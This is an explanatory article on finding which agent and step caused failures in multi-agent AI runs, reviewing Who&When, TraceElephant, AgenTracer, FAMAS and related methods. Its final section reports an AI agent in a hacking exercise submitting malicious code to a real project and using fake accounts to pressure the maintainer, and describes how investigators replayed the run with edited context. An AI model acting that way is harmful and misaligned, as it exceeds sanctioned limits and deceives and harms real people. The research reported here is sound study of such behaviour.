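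Such checks need careful interpretation. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions about brevity in the prompt after Anthropic had announced the removal of the length limit. But the phrase the user quoted, "short and concise", is not in Anthropic's published wording of the limit, so both accounts may be true. The user also wrote a script to counteract five unwanted behaviours and found that the results improved. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script changed five things at once, so we cannot tell which of them mattered.

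A company's report is much weaker evidence that its list of causes is complete. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's executives first attributed the problems to changes made to reduce waiting times and token use, and only later described three mistakes. Anthropic also expanded its account in 2025. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from early September that listed a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as resolved. The later report describes what seems to be the same bug, adds that it may have affected Opus 3, and dates the fix for that model to 12 September.

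The report also cannot establish why Anthropic made the changes. Many users suspected that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes. Both explanations can be true, because all three changes were meant to reduce waiting or token use, which also saves computing power.

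The report also omits how many sessions each change affected and, except for the 3% drop, how much each change worsened results. Anthropic has promised to introduce risky changes gradually from now on, which could provide these figures for future changes. If it randomly chose which users received each change first, it could compare users with and without the change on the same days, even while other changes were under way.

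## Who&When: naming the agent and step at fault from a log

Anthropic's engineers could test a suspected cause by changing Claude Code and running it again. But often a developer has only the log of a failed run, and in a system with several agents that can mean reading a hundred messages to find the one that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could do this instead. They formally defined the task and released Who&When, a set of labelled failures that most later work on the problem uses.

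### What makes an error decisive

The definition covers systems whose agents take turns, so that exactly one agent acts at each step. A run τ is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If τ′ is the resulting run, then:

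Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. A run can contain several, which form the set C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ(i, t) = 1}. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest decisive error, the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t.

For example, in an invented log, a customer asks four agents what three nights at the Park Hotel cost with breakfast. A room costs 120 euros a night and breakfast 15 euros a day, so the right answer is 405 euros.

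1. The planner asks the searcher for both prices.
2. The searcher opens the page of a different hotel, the Park Inn.
3. The searcher notices the wrong name, opens the right page and reports both prices correctly.
4. The calculator multiplies the room price by three but adds only one breakfast, which gives 375 euros.
5. The planner passes the total to the writer.
6. The writer tells the customer that the stay costs 375 euros.

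Steps 2 and 4 are mistakes. If the searcher had opened the right page immediately, the calculator would still have left out two breakfasts, so Δ(searcher, 2) = 0. If the calculator had added three breakfasts, the customer would have received the right answer, so Δ(calculator, 4) = 1. The calculator's error is the only one in C(τ), so it gets the blame.

Suppose the planner also had to check the total at step 5. Catching the mistake there would have made the run succeed too, so C(τ) would contain both steps, and the rule would still select step 4. The rule gives every such run a single answer and favours the origin of an error over a later failure to catch it. It doesn't necessarily identify the best repair, since a working check at step 5 might catch many other mistakes. A later section discusses whether the blame belongs to a single step.

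The set can also be empty. If the searcher had also reported a wrong room price, correcting either mistake alone would leave the total wrong, so neither would be decisive.

The definition of a decisive mistake makes sense only if correcting a step changes the later steps that depend on it and leaves unrelated mistakes in place. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the searcher at step 2 would also repair the calculation at step 4. Every mistake would then be decisive, and the earliest one would always get the blame.

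### 184 failures and their labels

Who&When contains 184 logs from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of the systems, each a team of agents for one question. Each team supplied one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, open files and do other specialised work. These logs have 5 to 130 steps, with an average of about 52. All the questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks of practical questions that often require web research. The logs record each agent's output but not all of its input, an omission the next section examines.

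Three experts labelled each log with the agent at fault, the step and the reason. They divided the logs among themselves, and each marked the labels they were unsure of, between 15% and 30% of their total. They discussed those labels until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, for example, the annotator had to visit the same websites to see whether the fact was there.

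The annotators did not correct the step and rerun the system, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened if they had. Their instructions also differ from the formal definition. Under the guideline reprinted in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), annotators should pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, then the first step at which that agent made any mistake. If the calculator had made a harmless slip early in the hotel log, annotators following this guideline would label that slip as the step at fault.

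Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 long logs and considered 14 of them uncertain, including seven where they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label 53% of the time on the 15 clear cases and 7% on the uncertain ones. In five of the clear cases, the labelled step is one where a content filter blocked a model call, not one where an agent made a mistake, and an error message makes that step easy to spot. Scores on Who&When therefore measure agreement with three annotators, and a method that found the true cause every time would probably still score well below 100%.

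### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, mainly with GPT-4o:

- All at once: the model receives the question and the whole log, and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model sees the log one step at a time and decides whether the newest step contains a mistake. The search ends at the first "yes".
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions.

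The hotel log would be difficult for two of these methods. Step-by-step reading could stop at step 2, because the model has not yet seen the searcher correct itself. Binary search first makes the model choose between steps 1–3 and steps 4–6, but both halves contain a mistake.

The researchers ran each method with and without the correct answer to the question. The table averages the two.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
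|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Binary search | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Random guess, as published | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |

The paper's best-known figures are 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent, from the all-at-once method, and 14.2% in naming the step, from the step-by-step method. Both figures give the group of short logs and the group of long logs equal weight, although there are more than twice as many short logs.

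The published accuracy for randomly guessing the step at fault in the short logs, 19%, looks too high. Guessing would be that accurate if the logs had about five steps, but they average nearly nine. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recalculated the accuracy as 12%.

That correction makes the 2025 methods look better, but in the same paper Naagarajan and Streif show that they compare poorly with rules that name the same step for every log. On the short logs, always naming the second step was right 26% of the time. The best original result was 25.5%, from step-by-step reading with the task's correct answer supplied. On the long logs, the best such rule was right 13% of the time, compared with 9% for the best original method. They chose each rule using half the logs and scored it on the other half, so these scores don't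 come from fitting the rules to the test logs.

### Why the methods differ, and why long logs are harder

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much text the model reads at once. Naming the agent at fault requires comparing several agents' behaviour over the whole run, so the complete log helps. The model can also name the right agent without identifying which of that agent's twenty messages contained the error. Naming the step requires finding one place in a long text, which was difficult for the models of the time, and reading the log in small pieces made it easier.

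Ma and colleagues found a more mundane reason, which is that the original prompt did not number the steps. A model that read the whole log therefore had to count messages to give a step number. In 21% of the short logs and 14% of the long ones, GPT-4o named a step beyond the end of the log. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps, its accuracy rose from 15% to 40% on the short logs and from 6% to 21% on the long ones, well above the original step-by-step results. Step-by-step reading never required counting, because the program kept track of which step it was showing, so much of the method's apparent advantage came from avoiding counting errors.

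All three methods did worse on longer logs, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps they almost never identified the step at fault. Some decline is unavoidable, since a random guess has a 10% chance of being right in a ten-step log and a 1% chance in a hundred-step log. Step-by-step reading declined the most, probably because each extra step is another chance to stop too early. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it has a 60% chance of reading ten correct steps without flagging one, but only an 8% chance of reading fifty.

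A rough location may be enough for a developer who will read that part of the log anyway. On the long logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the label 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then examined only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the long logs from 8% to 12%, but used about 149,000 tokens per log instead of 88,000.

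The Who&When paper suggests that the methods are more useful for finding patterns across many failures than for diagnosing a single one. Across all the long logs, each method most often blamed Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, which is also the agent most often at fault in the labels. This is weak evidence, because a method that always blamed the web-browsing agent would match the labels in the same way.

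### Results with current models

In 2025, reasoning models brought little improvement. OpenAI's o1 named the right step in 14% of the long logs when it read step by step, and DeepSeek R1 in 7%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report much better results from newer models:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
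|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 68% | 52% | 36% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 82% | 51% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 79% | 46% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 68% | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 57% | 51% | 25% |

The percentages are all consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the dataset. Opus 5's 50.79% is 32 of the 63 short logs, and its 35.71% is 10 of the 28 long ones. Each long log accounts for 3.6 percentage points, and Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long logs is one log. A 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 28 runs from about 21% to 54%.

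These results can't rank the new models, but they do show progress. The increase on long logs from the original 9% to 36% is too large to put down to chance. The increase from the 21% that GPT-4o reached with numbered steps could be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better at this task. This holds among the seven small models they tested (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). But the best small model named only 22% of the steps at fault in the short logs and 11% in the long ones, while the weakest commercial results were 43% and 25%.

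### Reading the faulty step from a model's activations

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the small models contain information about the faulty step that their answers don't reflect. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum:

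s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ is the list of activations, rescaled so that each number has a comparable range. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that steps labelled as faulty get high scores, and leaves the language model unchanged. For a new log, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score as the step at fault.

The probes identified the labelled step in 37% to 48% of the short logs, depending on the model, and in 18% to 29% of the long ones. The best of three prompting methods for each model identified it in 11% to 24% of the short logs and 4% to 18% of the long ones. For Qwen 7B, a probe was right on 48% of the short logs and the best prompting method on 14%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

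But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, while the prompted models received no examples. A probe could therefore learn the annotators' habits, including where in a log they tend to place the blame. Position is usually available to a probe because the model tracks word order in its activations. The paper reports no comparison between the probes and a rule based on position.

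Naagarajan and Streif's results allow a rough comparison between the probes and a rule that always names the same step. On 63 short logs, always naming the second step would be right about 16 times, and the probes were right 23 to 30 times. On 28 long logs, the best fixed step would be right about four times, and the probes were right five to eight times. Position alone could therefore account for at least half of the probes' success on the short logs and nearly all of the weakest probe's success on the long ones. Some of the rest could come from combining position with the length of the log and the name of the agent. The researchers also trained two probes for every layer of each model, so if they reported the one that did best on the test logs, luck would have raised its score.

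A fairer control would be a classifier trained on the same logs but given only the step number, the log's length and the agent's name. If the probes clearly beat it, the activations contain something about the error itself. Position alone can be a strong predictor. In Naagarajan and Streif's own set of failed τ-bench shop runs, where most agents gave up, always naming the last step is right 96% of the time. Some methods use position explicitly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes StepFinder, whose scoring formula favours certain positions.

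Zheng and colleagues then tried to use the information to improve the model's answers. They looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on, whose attention fell mostly on the labelled step in the training logs. For a new log, their method, called grafting, picks a step by a vote across these heads and pushes the model's output towards that step's number. Grafting raised step accuracy for all seven models. With Qwen 7B, it rose from 14% to 30% on the short logs and from 7% to 11% on the long ones. The signal can therefore improve answers, but it may not concern errors, since heads chosen by their match with the labels may also favour certain positions.

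Methods that learn from other data may provide better evidence. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate training set and used it to learn a representation of each step from a model's activations. Their method beat the strongest alternative by 5.7 points on the short logs and 9.2 on the long ones. It had less chance to learn the habits of Who&When's annotators, although faulty steps may tend to occur in similar positions in other datasets too.

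### Turning a log into a causal graph

A log lists steps in the order they happened, but an error spreads only to steps that use the faulty step's result. Several methods from 2026 therefore use a model to convert the log into a graph, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that depend on it. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs the resulting count. The graph is 12 → 16 → 19, and the method identifies the comparison at step 16 as the error.

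In the hotel log, the useful arrows would be 3 → 4 → 5 → 6. Nothing from the wrong page reached the calculator, so following the arrows backwards from the wrong total never leads to step 2.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a method that first divides the log into subtasks. A model then writes the criteria that a correct result for each subtask must meet. CHIEF works back from the last subtask, finds those that miss their criteria, and searches them for suspect agents and steps. It blames a suspect step if the step's input was sound, and otherwise follows the causal graph further back. It excludes mistakes that a later step corrected.

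*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts at the step where the failure becomes visible. It traces back the information used in that step, then works forward, marking where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. It also searches separately for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action. Tracing information alone can miss these loops, because the fault may lie in the decision to keep trying. A model then compares up to four candidates and judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

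*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws an arrow from one step to a later one only if a model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It picks a suspect from the whole graph and then examines its neighbours. For each candidate, a model rewrites the log with every step up to that point corrected and predicts the final answer. The strongest suspect is the candidate whose correction most increases the match between the predicted answer and the right one.

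None of the three methods runs the agent system again, so a model has to estimate what a correction would have changed. This can affect which step is blamed, as in one of the logs examined with DCFA. The agents had to find the character missing from a short program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8 the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on, and at step 12 the assistant made up a solution from them. The system answered "k", but the right answer was a backtick. DCFA attributes the failure to step 12, as the annotators did, on the grounds that correcting step 8 or 9 would not have been enough. But DCFA leaves the later steps unchanged when it tests an early correction, so the made-up solution stays in the log. Under the formal definition, the assistant would have received complete definitions after a correction at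 step 8 and might have solved the puzzle, which would put step 8 at fault.

The table compares the share of steps each method named correctly. The two prompts in the first rows include the whole numbered log, and the GPT-5 prompt also includes the annotators' guideline.

| Method | Model | Correct answer supplied | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | GPT-4o | Yes | 40% | 21% |
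| Single prompt | GPT-5 | Yes | 46% | 24% |
| DCFA | GPT-5 | Yes | 48% | 24% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 52% | 29% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 46% | 29% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 50% | 33% |

The papers report larger gains than this table suggests, because their baselines include the original all-at-once prompt. In the DCFA paper, that prompt scores 16% on the short logs and 3% on the long ones with GPT-5, so the graph appears to add 32 and 21 points. Compared with Ma and colleagues' improved prompt, the graph adds about two points on the short logs and less than one on the long ones. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-5, but most of the apparent gain could come from fixing the prompt.

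The evidence for EMFA's improvement is stronger. With the same model and without the correct answer, it beats the numbered prompt by about 10 points on the short logs and 12 on the long ones. Removing the search for spreading errors cut its accuracy on the long logs from 33% to 2%. Removing the search for loops hardly affected accuracy on the long logs but cut it from 50% to 33% on the short ones. EMFA worked better with GPT-4o than with three newer models, which scored about 40% on the short logs. Its detailed rules for assigning responsibility may therefore suit GPT-4o better than other models, and they may also fit these annotators' choices better than another team's. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the long logs is two logs out of 58.

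Using graphs also takes more tokens and time. CHIEF uses about 55,000 tokens on a long log, compared with 22,000 for a single prompt, and DCFA takes about five minutes per log instead of 15 seconds. To divide a log into subtasks, CHIEF retrieves similar solved examples from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same benchmarks that supplied Who&When's questions. CHIEF excludes the question under examination, but a developer with a new kind of task would have no such collection of examples.

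Without a graph, Opus 5 correctly named the step at fault in 51% of the short logs and 36% of the long ones. This is about as accurate as EMFA with GPT-4o, although Opus 5 was tested on only half the logs. None of the three papers reports results with Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, so it is unknown how much a graph would help a model that already does this well from the plain log.

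## TraceElephant: finding the fault with full traces and re-execution

Developers who debug their own agent system usually have more evidence than a Who&When log contains. They can record what each component received as well as what it produced, and they can run the system again. TraceElephant, a benchmark from April 2026, provides both the full record and a system to rerun. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting 380 runs and keeping the 220 that failed. Of these, 85 came from CaptainAgent and 91 from Magentic-One, the systems behind the Who&When logs. The other 44 came from SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software. The benchmark treats SWE-agent's planning and tool use as separate components, so a failure can be attributed to either.

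### What the inputs reveal

Chen and colleagues recorded the inputs by placing a small program between each system and its language model. The program saves every request and reply and passes them on unchanged. Each trace also comes with metadata, including the prompts, the list of tools and the system's code.

The hotel log from the previous section shows why inputs matter. The calculator added one breakfast instead of three. If the harness had shortened the history and left out that the guest wanted breakfast every day, the calculator's answer was reasonable and the fault lies in the harness. Someone who reads only the outputs can't see this and would blame the calculator.

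Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 Who&When failures and concluded that at least 21%, or about 39, cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone. For one of these logs, they reran the original system to recover the missing inputs, which largely settled the attribution. They do not publish their criteria for this count, so the 21% is a rough estimate.

The TraceElephant paper then measured how much the extra information helps. GPT-4o received the correct answer to each task and could open any step of the trace.

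| Information available | Component named correctly | Step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace and re-execution | 67% | 33% |

Removing the inputs and metadata reduced accuracy far more for steps than for components. A model can often infer the component from the agents' roles, but to identify the step it needs the information each agent had received by then. Missing step numbers may also explain some of the drop. The paper lists the step number among the input fields and does not say whether the numbers were kept when the other inputs were removed. Ma and colleagues found that missing step numbers alone badly hurt accuracy on Who&When.

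Reading the whole trace at once identified 28% of the faulty steps, compared with 17% for reading it step by step. In the original Who&When result, step-by-step reading did better. The numbering may also explain this reversal, but Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the later prompts in step-by-step reading became too long for the model.

Even with everything available, GPT-4o named the wrong step in about 70% of the failures. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the labelled step fell in the first third of the trace and 52% when it fell in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble for twenty steps, whereas when an agent misreads a web page near the end, the evidence that contradicts its reading is close by.

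### Blaming the check that failed

TraceElephant also assigns blame by a different rule. Who&When looks for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant looks for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails

If a later component is meant to catch an error, the run is still recoverable until that component misses it, so the blame goes to the missed check.

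The paper includes a sample trace in which several agents plan a three-day visit to Walt Disney World. The version below adds an invented error at step 3.

1. The planner divides the request into subtasks.
2. The searcher lists the four theme parks.
3. The searcher reports that a standard ticket covers several parks a day. In fact it covers one.
4. The planner drafts a visit with two parks on the first day.
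5. The verifier, whose job is to check that the plan is feasible, approves it.
6. The planner recommends the visit with standard tickets.

The Who&When rule assigns the fault to the searcher at step 3, because a correct ticket rule would have led to a workable plan. TraceElephant's rule assigns it to the verifier at step 5, because a proper check would still have saved the run. Without a verifier, both rules would assign the fault to the searcher.

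In the sample trace, the verifier receives only a request to check whether the plan is feasible for a family. If it had no other information, it could not have compared the plan with the ticket rules, and changing what the system sends it would help more than rewriting its instructions.

Taken literally, the formula hardly ever applies before the end of a run, because an agent that varies at random might notice almost any mistake by luck, so some continuation nearly always succeeds. The annotators therefore considered only the recoveries that some component was responsible for, which required them to judge the components' roles. When they first labelled independently, their agreement was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa.

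### Rerunning from the suspected step

Each TraceElephant failure comes with a runnable copy of its system, so a suspicion can be tested. Chen and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. A model reads the full trace and names up to three suspects, each with a component, a step and a reason. It also writes down what each suspect step should have produced.
2. The system replays the run up to the suspect step.
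3. The program between the system and its model edits the input of that step to steer the component away from the mistake. In the hotel log, it might add that breakfast costs 15 euros on each of the three days.
4. The system continues for three more steps.
5. The method checks whether those steps match the expected result and whether the original problem has returned.

The reruns stop after three steps because many of these systems have design faults that would make the task fail later anyway, and because longer reruns vary more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can therefore show that a step caused trouble soon afterwards, but not that correcting it would have saved the run. Another weakness is that the same model names the suspected step and writes the expected result. If it suspects the wrong step and the edited input calls for a different result, the component will probably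 produce that result, and the wrong suspicion will seem confirmed.

Re-execution improved the results only slightly. The published percentages correspond to 67 correct steps out of 220 without it and 73 with it. When the model did not have the tasks' correct answers, the numbers were 57 and 60. A gain of six would be statistically significant only if re-execution never replaced a correct step with a wrong one.

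Developers who try this on their own system also have to restore the environment to its state at the suspect step. That is easy with a test database, but a website may have changed since the original run, and developers can't undo sending an email.

### A correction changes a probability

Who&When's definition of a decisive error assumes that a corrected run either succeeds or fails. A real rerun is random, so the same correction can work once and fail the next time. What a correction changes is the probability of success:

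effect of correcting step t = P(success after restarting at t with the correction) − P(success after restarting at t without it)

Suppose a correction raises the probability from 20% to 60%. A single corrected rerun still fails 40% of the time, and a developer who stopped there would dismiss the real cause. An uncorrected rerun succeeds 20% of the time, so a useless change has a one-in-five chance of looking like the repair. More reruns reduce both errors:

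| Successes required | Chance of recognising the real fix | Chance of accepting a useless change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 of 3 | 65% | 10% |
| 4 of 10 | 95% | 12% |
| 8 of 20 | 98% | 3% |

The table treats the 20% as known, but the developer usually has to estimate it by restarting the run without a change. By the formula in the AgentAssay section, reliably telling 60% from 20% takes about 20 reruns with the correction and 20 without. Testing three suspects at different steps would take about 120 reruns.

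The unchanged reruns must start at the same step as the corrected ones, because an earlier start reruns more steps that could turn out differently. If the hotel system restarts at step 1, the calculator may add three breakfasts this time. A developer who had changed the planner at step 1 would then wrongly credit that change for the fix.

### Using reruns to label training data

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reruns to produce labelled failures in bulk, so that a small model can learn to find faults from the log alone. The team, which is different from the one behind Who&When, took runs from six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They labelled more than 2,000 failures in two ways.

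For a failed run, the model DeepSeek-R1 received the trace, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, it proposed a small correction that was not supposed to reveal the answer, and the system reran all the later steps. If the rerun failed, DeepSeek-R1 moved on to the next step. The first step whose correction led to success became the label for the fault.

DeepSeek-R1 corrupted a randomly chosen step of a successful run, and the system continued from there. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was labelled as the fault.

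Both procedures rely on a single rerun per step, so chance can produce wrong labels. Suppose the real mistake is at step 11, and a rerun after correcting any one of the first ten steps has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck. The search then has an 89% chance of stopping before step 11, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. If correcting step 11 gives a 60% chance of success, the search names the right step only about 6% of the time. If the chance of lucky success were 2% instead of 20%, the search would stop too early in only 18% of cases. The quality of the labels therefore depends on how often these systems succeed by luck when restarted, which the paper does not report. Planted faults have the reverse problem, because a successful run may fail when restarted even if nobody has corrupted it.

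Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Half the reward was for naming the right agent. The other half depended on the distance d between the named step and the labelled one:

step reward = exp(−d² / 2)

An exact answer scores 1, an answer one step away scores 0.61, and an answer two steps away scores 0.14. The partial credit lets the model learn from answers that are close but not exact.

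When given the correct answers, the model named 4% of the steps at fault in Who&When's short logs and 2% in the long ones before training, and 43% and 21% after. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, reached 41% and 17%, though the gap on the long logs amounts to only two of 58 logs. Without the correct answers, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead on the short logs. GPT-4o did about as well as the trained model once Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in its prompt. AgenTracer's practical advantage is therefore mainly that a small model is cheaper to run.

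Zhang and colleagues also gave the model's diagnoses to three agent systems, which used them in further attempts at their tasks. Scores rose by 4.8 to 14.2 points, while the feedback methods used for comparison raised scores less or lowered them. The experiment had no group that tried again without feedback, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the diagnoses.

### Comparing many runs of the same task

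Random variation makes it harder to test a single correction, but it can also help locate faults. If a task sometimes succeeds, a developer can run it many times without changing anything and look for actions that are common in the failures and rare in the successes. Programmers have long used this method, called spectrum analysis, to find faults in ordinary code. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted it to agents in their tool, FAMAS.

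One example in TraceElephant is a question about a university paper on how many fish a dragon would need to eat. In the failed run, Magentic-One searched the web with an inaccurate description at step 3, got the wrong results, made a new plan, and ran much the same search at step 21. A language model given this log identified step 11, where an agent had reported a missing file, as the cause. In further runs of the task, the inaccurate search recurred in the failures, while the successful runs used a better one.

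FAMAS reruns each failed task 20 times. A language model then reduces every log to a list of entries that give the agent, its action and the resulting state, and groups entries that mean the same thing. The basic score for an action is an older formula named Kulczynski2:

K = ½ × [f / F + f / (f + s)]

Here F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. The first fraction is high if most failures include the action, and the second is high if most runs with the action fail. Suppose 12 of the 21 runs failed:

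| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate search | 10 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 0.87 |
| Making a plan | 12 of 12 | 9 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Missing file | 1 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0.54 |

Ge and colleagues multiply K by three further factors:

S = K × α × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action appears. Neither can exceed 1, so together they raise a score at most fourfold. α depends on n, the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run:

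α = 1 + log(n) / log(1/0.9)

An action that occurs once has an α of 1, and one that occurs twice has an α of 7.6, so an action the agent repeated will outrank almost any action it took once. (Within K, a run that repeats an action counts slightly less, by a factor of 0.9 for each repeat.) This weighting suits Magentic-One, which often retries a failing step, but it could mislead in a system where the agent makes the decisive mistake once and then repeats harmless work.

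On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of failures and the right action in 29.4%. It did best on the long logs, where it got 41% of actions right, compared with 24% for the basic formula. The 41% is slightly above the 39% of steps that Opus 4.8 identified correctly from the logs alone, but the two measures differ because FAMAS identifies a kind of action, so one answer can cover both step 3 and step 21.

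The method finds correlations, and a symptom can correlate with failure as strongly as a cause does. For example, the message that delivers a particular wrong answer appears only in failed runs. If no run succeeds, the second fraction in K is 1 for every action, so the basic score reflects only how common each action is. The method is also slow, taking 105 minutes per diagnosis on average and about four hours for the long logs.

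Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild FAMAS and AgenTracer for TraceElephant. They could not match the published results and left both methods out of their comparison.

### The first difference from a successful run

A developer can also compare a successful run and a failed run of the same task. Cuadron and colleagues did this in the study that led them to correct τ-bench. They define a decisive deviation as the earliest point where the failed run's actions differ from those of the successful run.

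The definition is easy to apply but does not establish a cause. If one agent begins with an extra flight search and later books the wrong flight, the harmless search counts as decisive because it is the first difference. To find which differences matter, Cuadron and colleagues separated actions that change the environment, such as booking or refunding, from those that only gather information. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind it had than the successful run, and estimated how each extra or missing action affected the odds of success.

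| Model | Tasks | Odds multiplied by, per environment-changing action | Odds multiplied by, per other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Shop | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | 0.08 | 0.91 |

An agent with a 75% chance of success has odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.04 cuts the chance of success to about 11%, while multiplying them by 0.81 cuts it to about 71%. Environment-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

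Much of this result follows from τ-bench's check of the final database, which only environment-changing actions can alter. An extra booking will therefore nearly always fail the check, while an extra search can't fail it by itself. The counts also leave out each action's arguments, as AgentAssay's fingerprints do. A wrong booking may result from an earlier search that the agent misread, so the analysis shows where the damage occurs, which may not be where the error began.

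It is still a good guide to where a safeguard belongs. Cuadron and colleagues' system, SABER, asks the customer to confirm each action that changes the environment, reminds the agent of the relevant rules beforehand and trims the history. On the corrected airline tasks, it raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by 19.7 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 8.2 and GPT-5's by 3.1. On the corrected shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it. The simulated customer has access to the correct outcome, so its confirmations also give the agent information that a real, less attentive customer might not provide.

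### Replaying a cyberattack with one fact changed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, showed in October 2026 that reruns can also test an explanation of why an agent did something. In July it had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The agent was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

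In its written reasoning, the agent called the people it was attacking "personas". This suggested that it had attacked them because it thought they were simulated characters in the exercise. If so, evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by restarting the run just before the agent submitted the malicious code. In long tasks the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary, so the researchers could edit the summary to change what the agent knew. They inserted as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. The agent could then continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the replies to its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. In separate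 reruns, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

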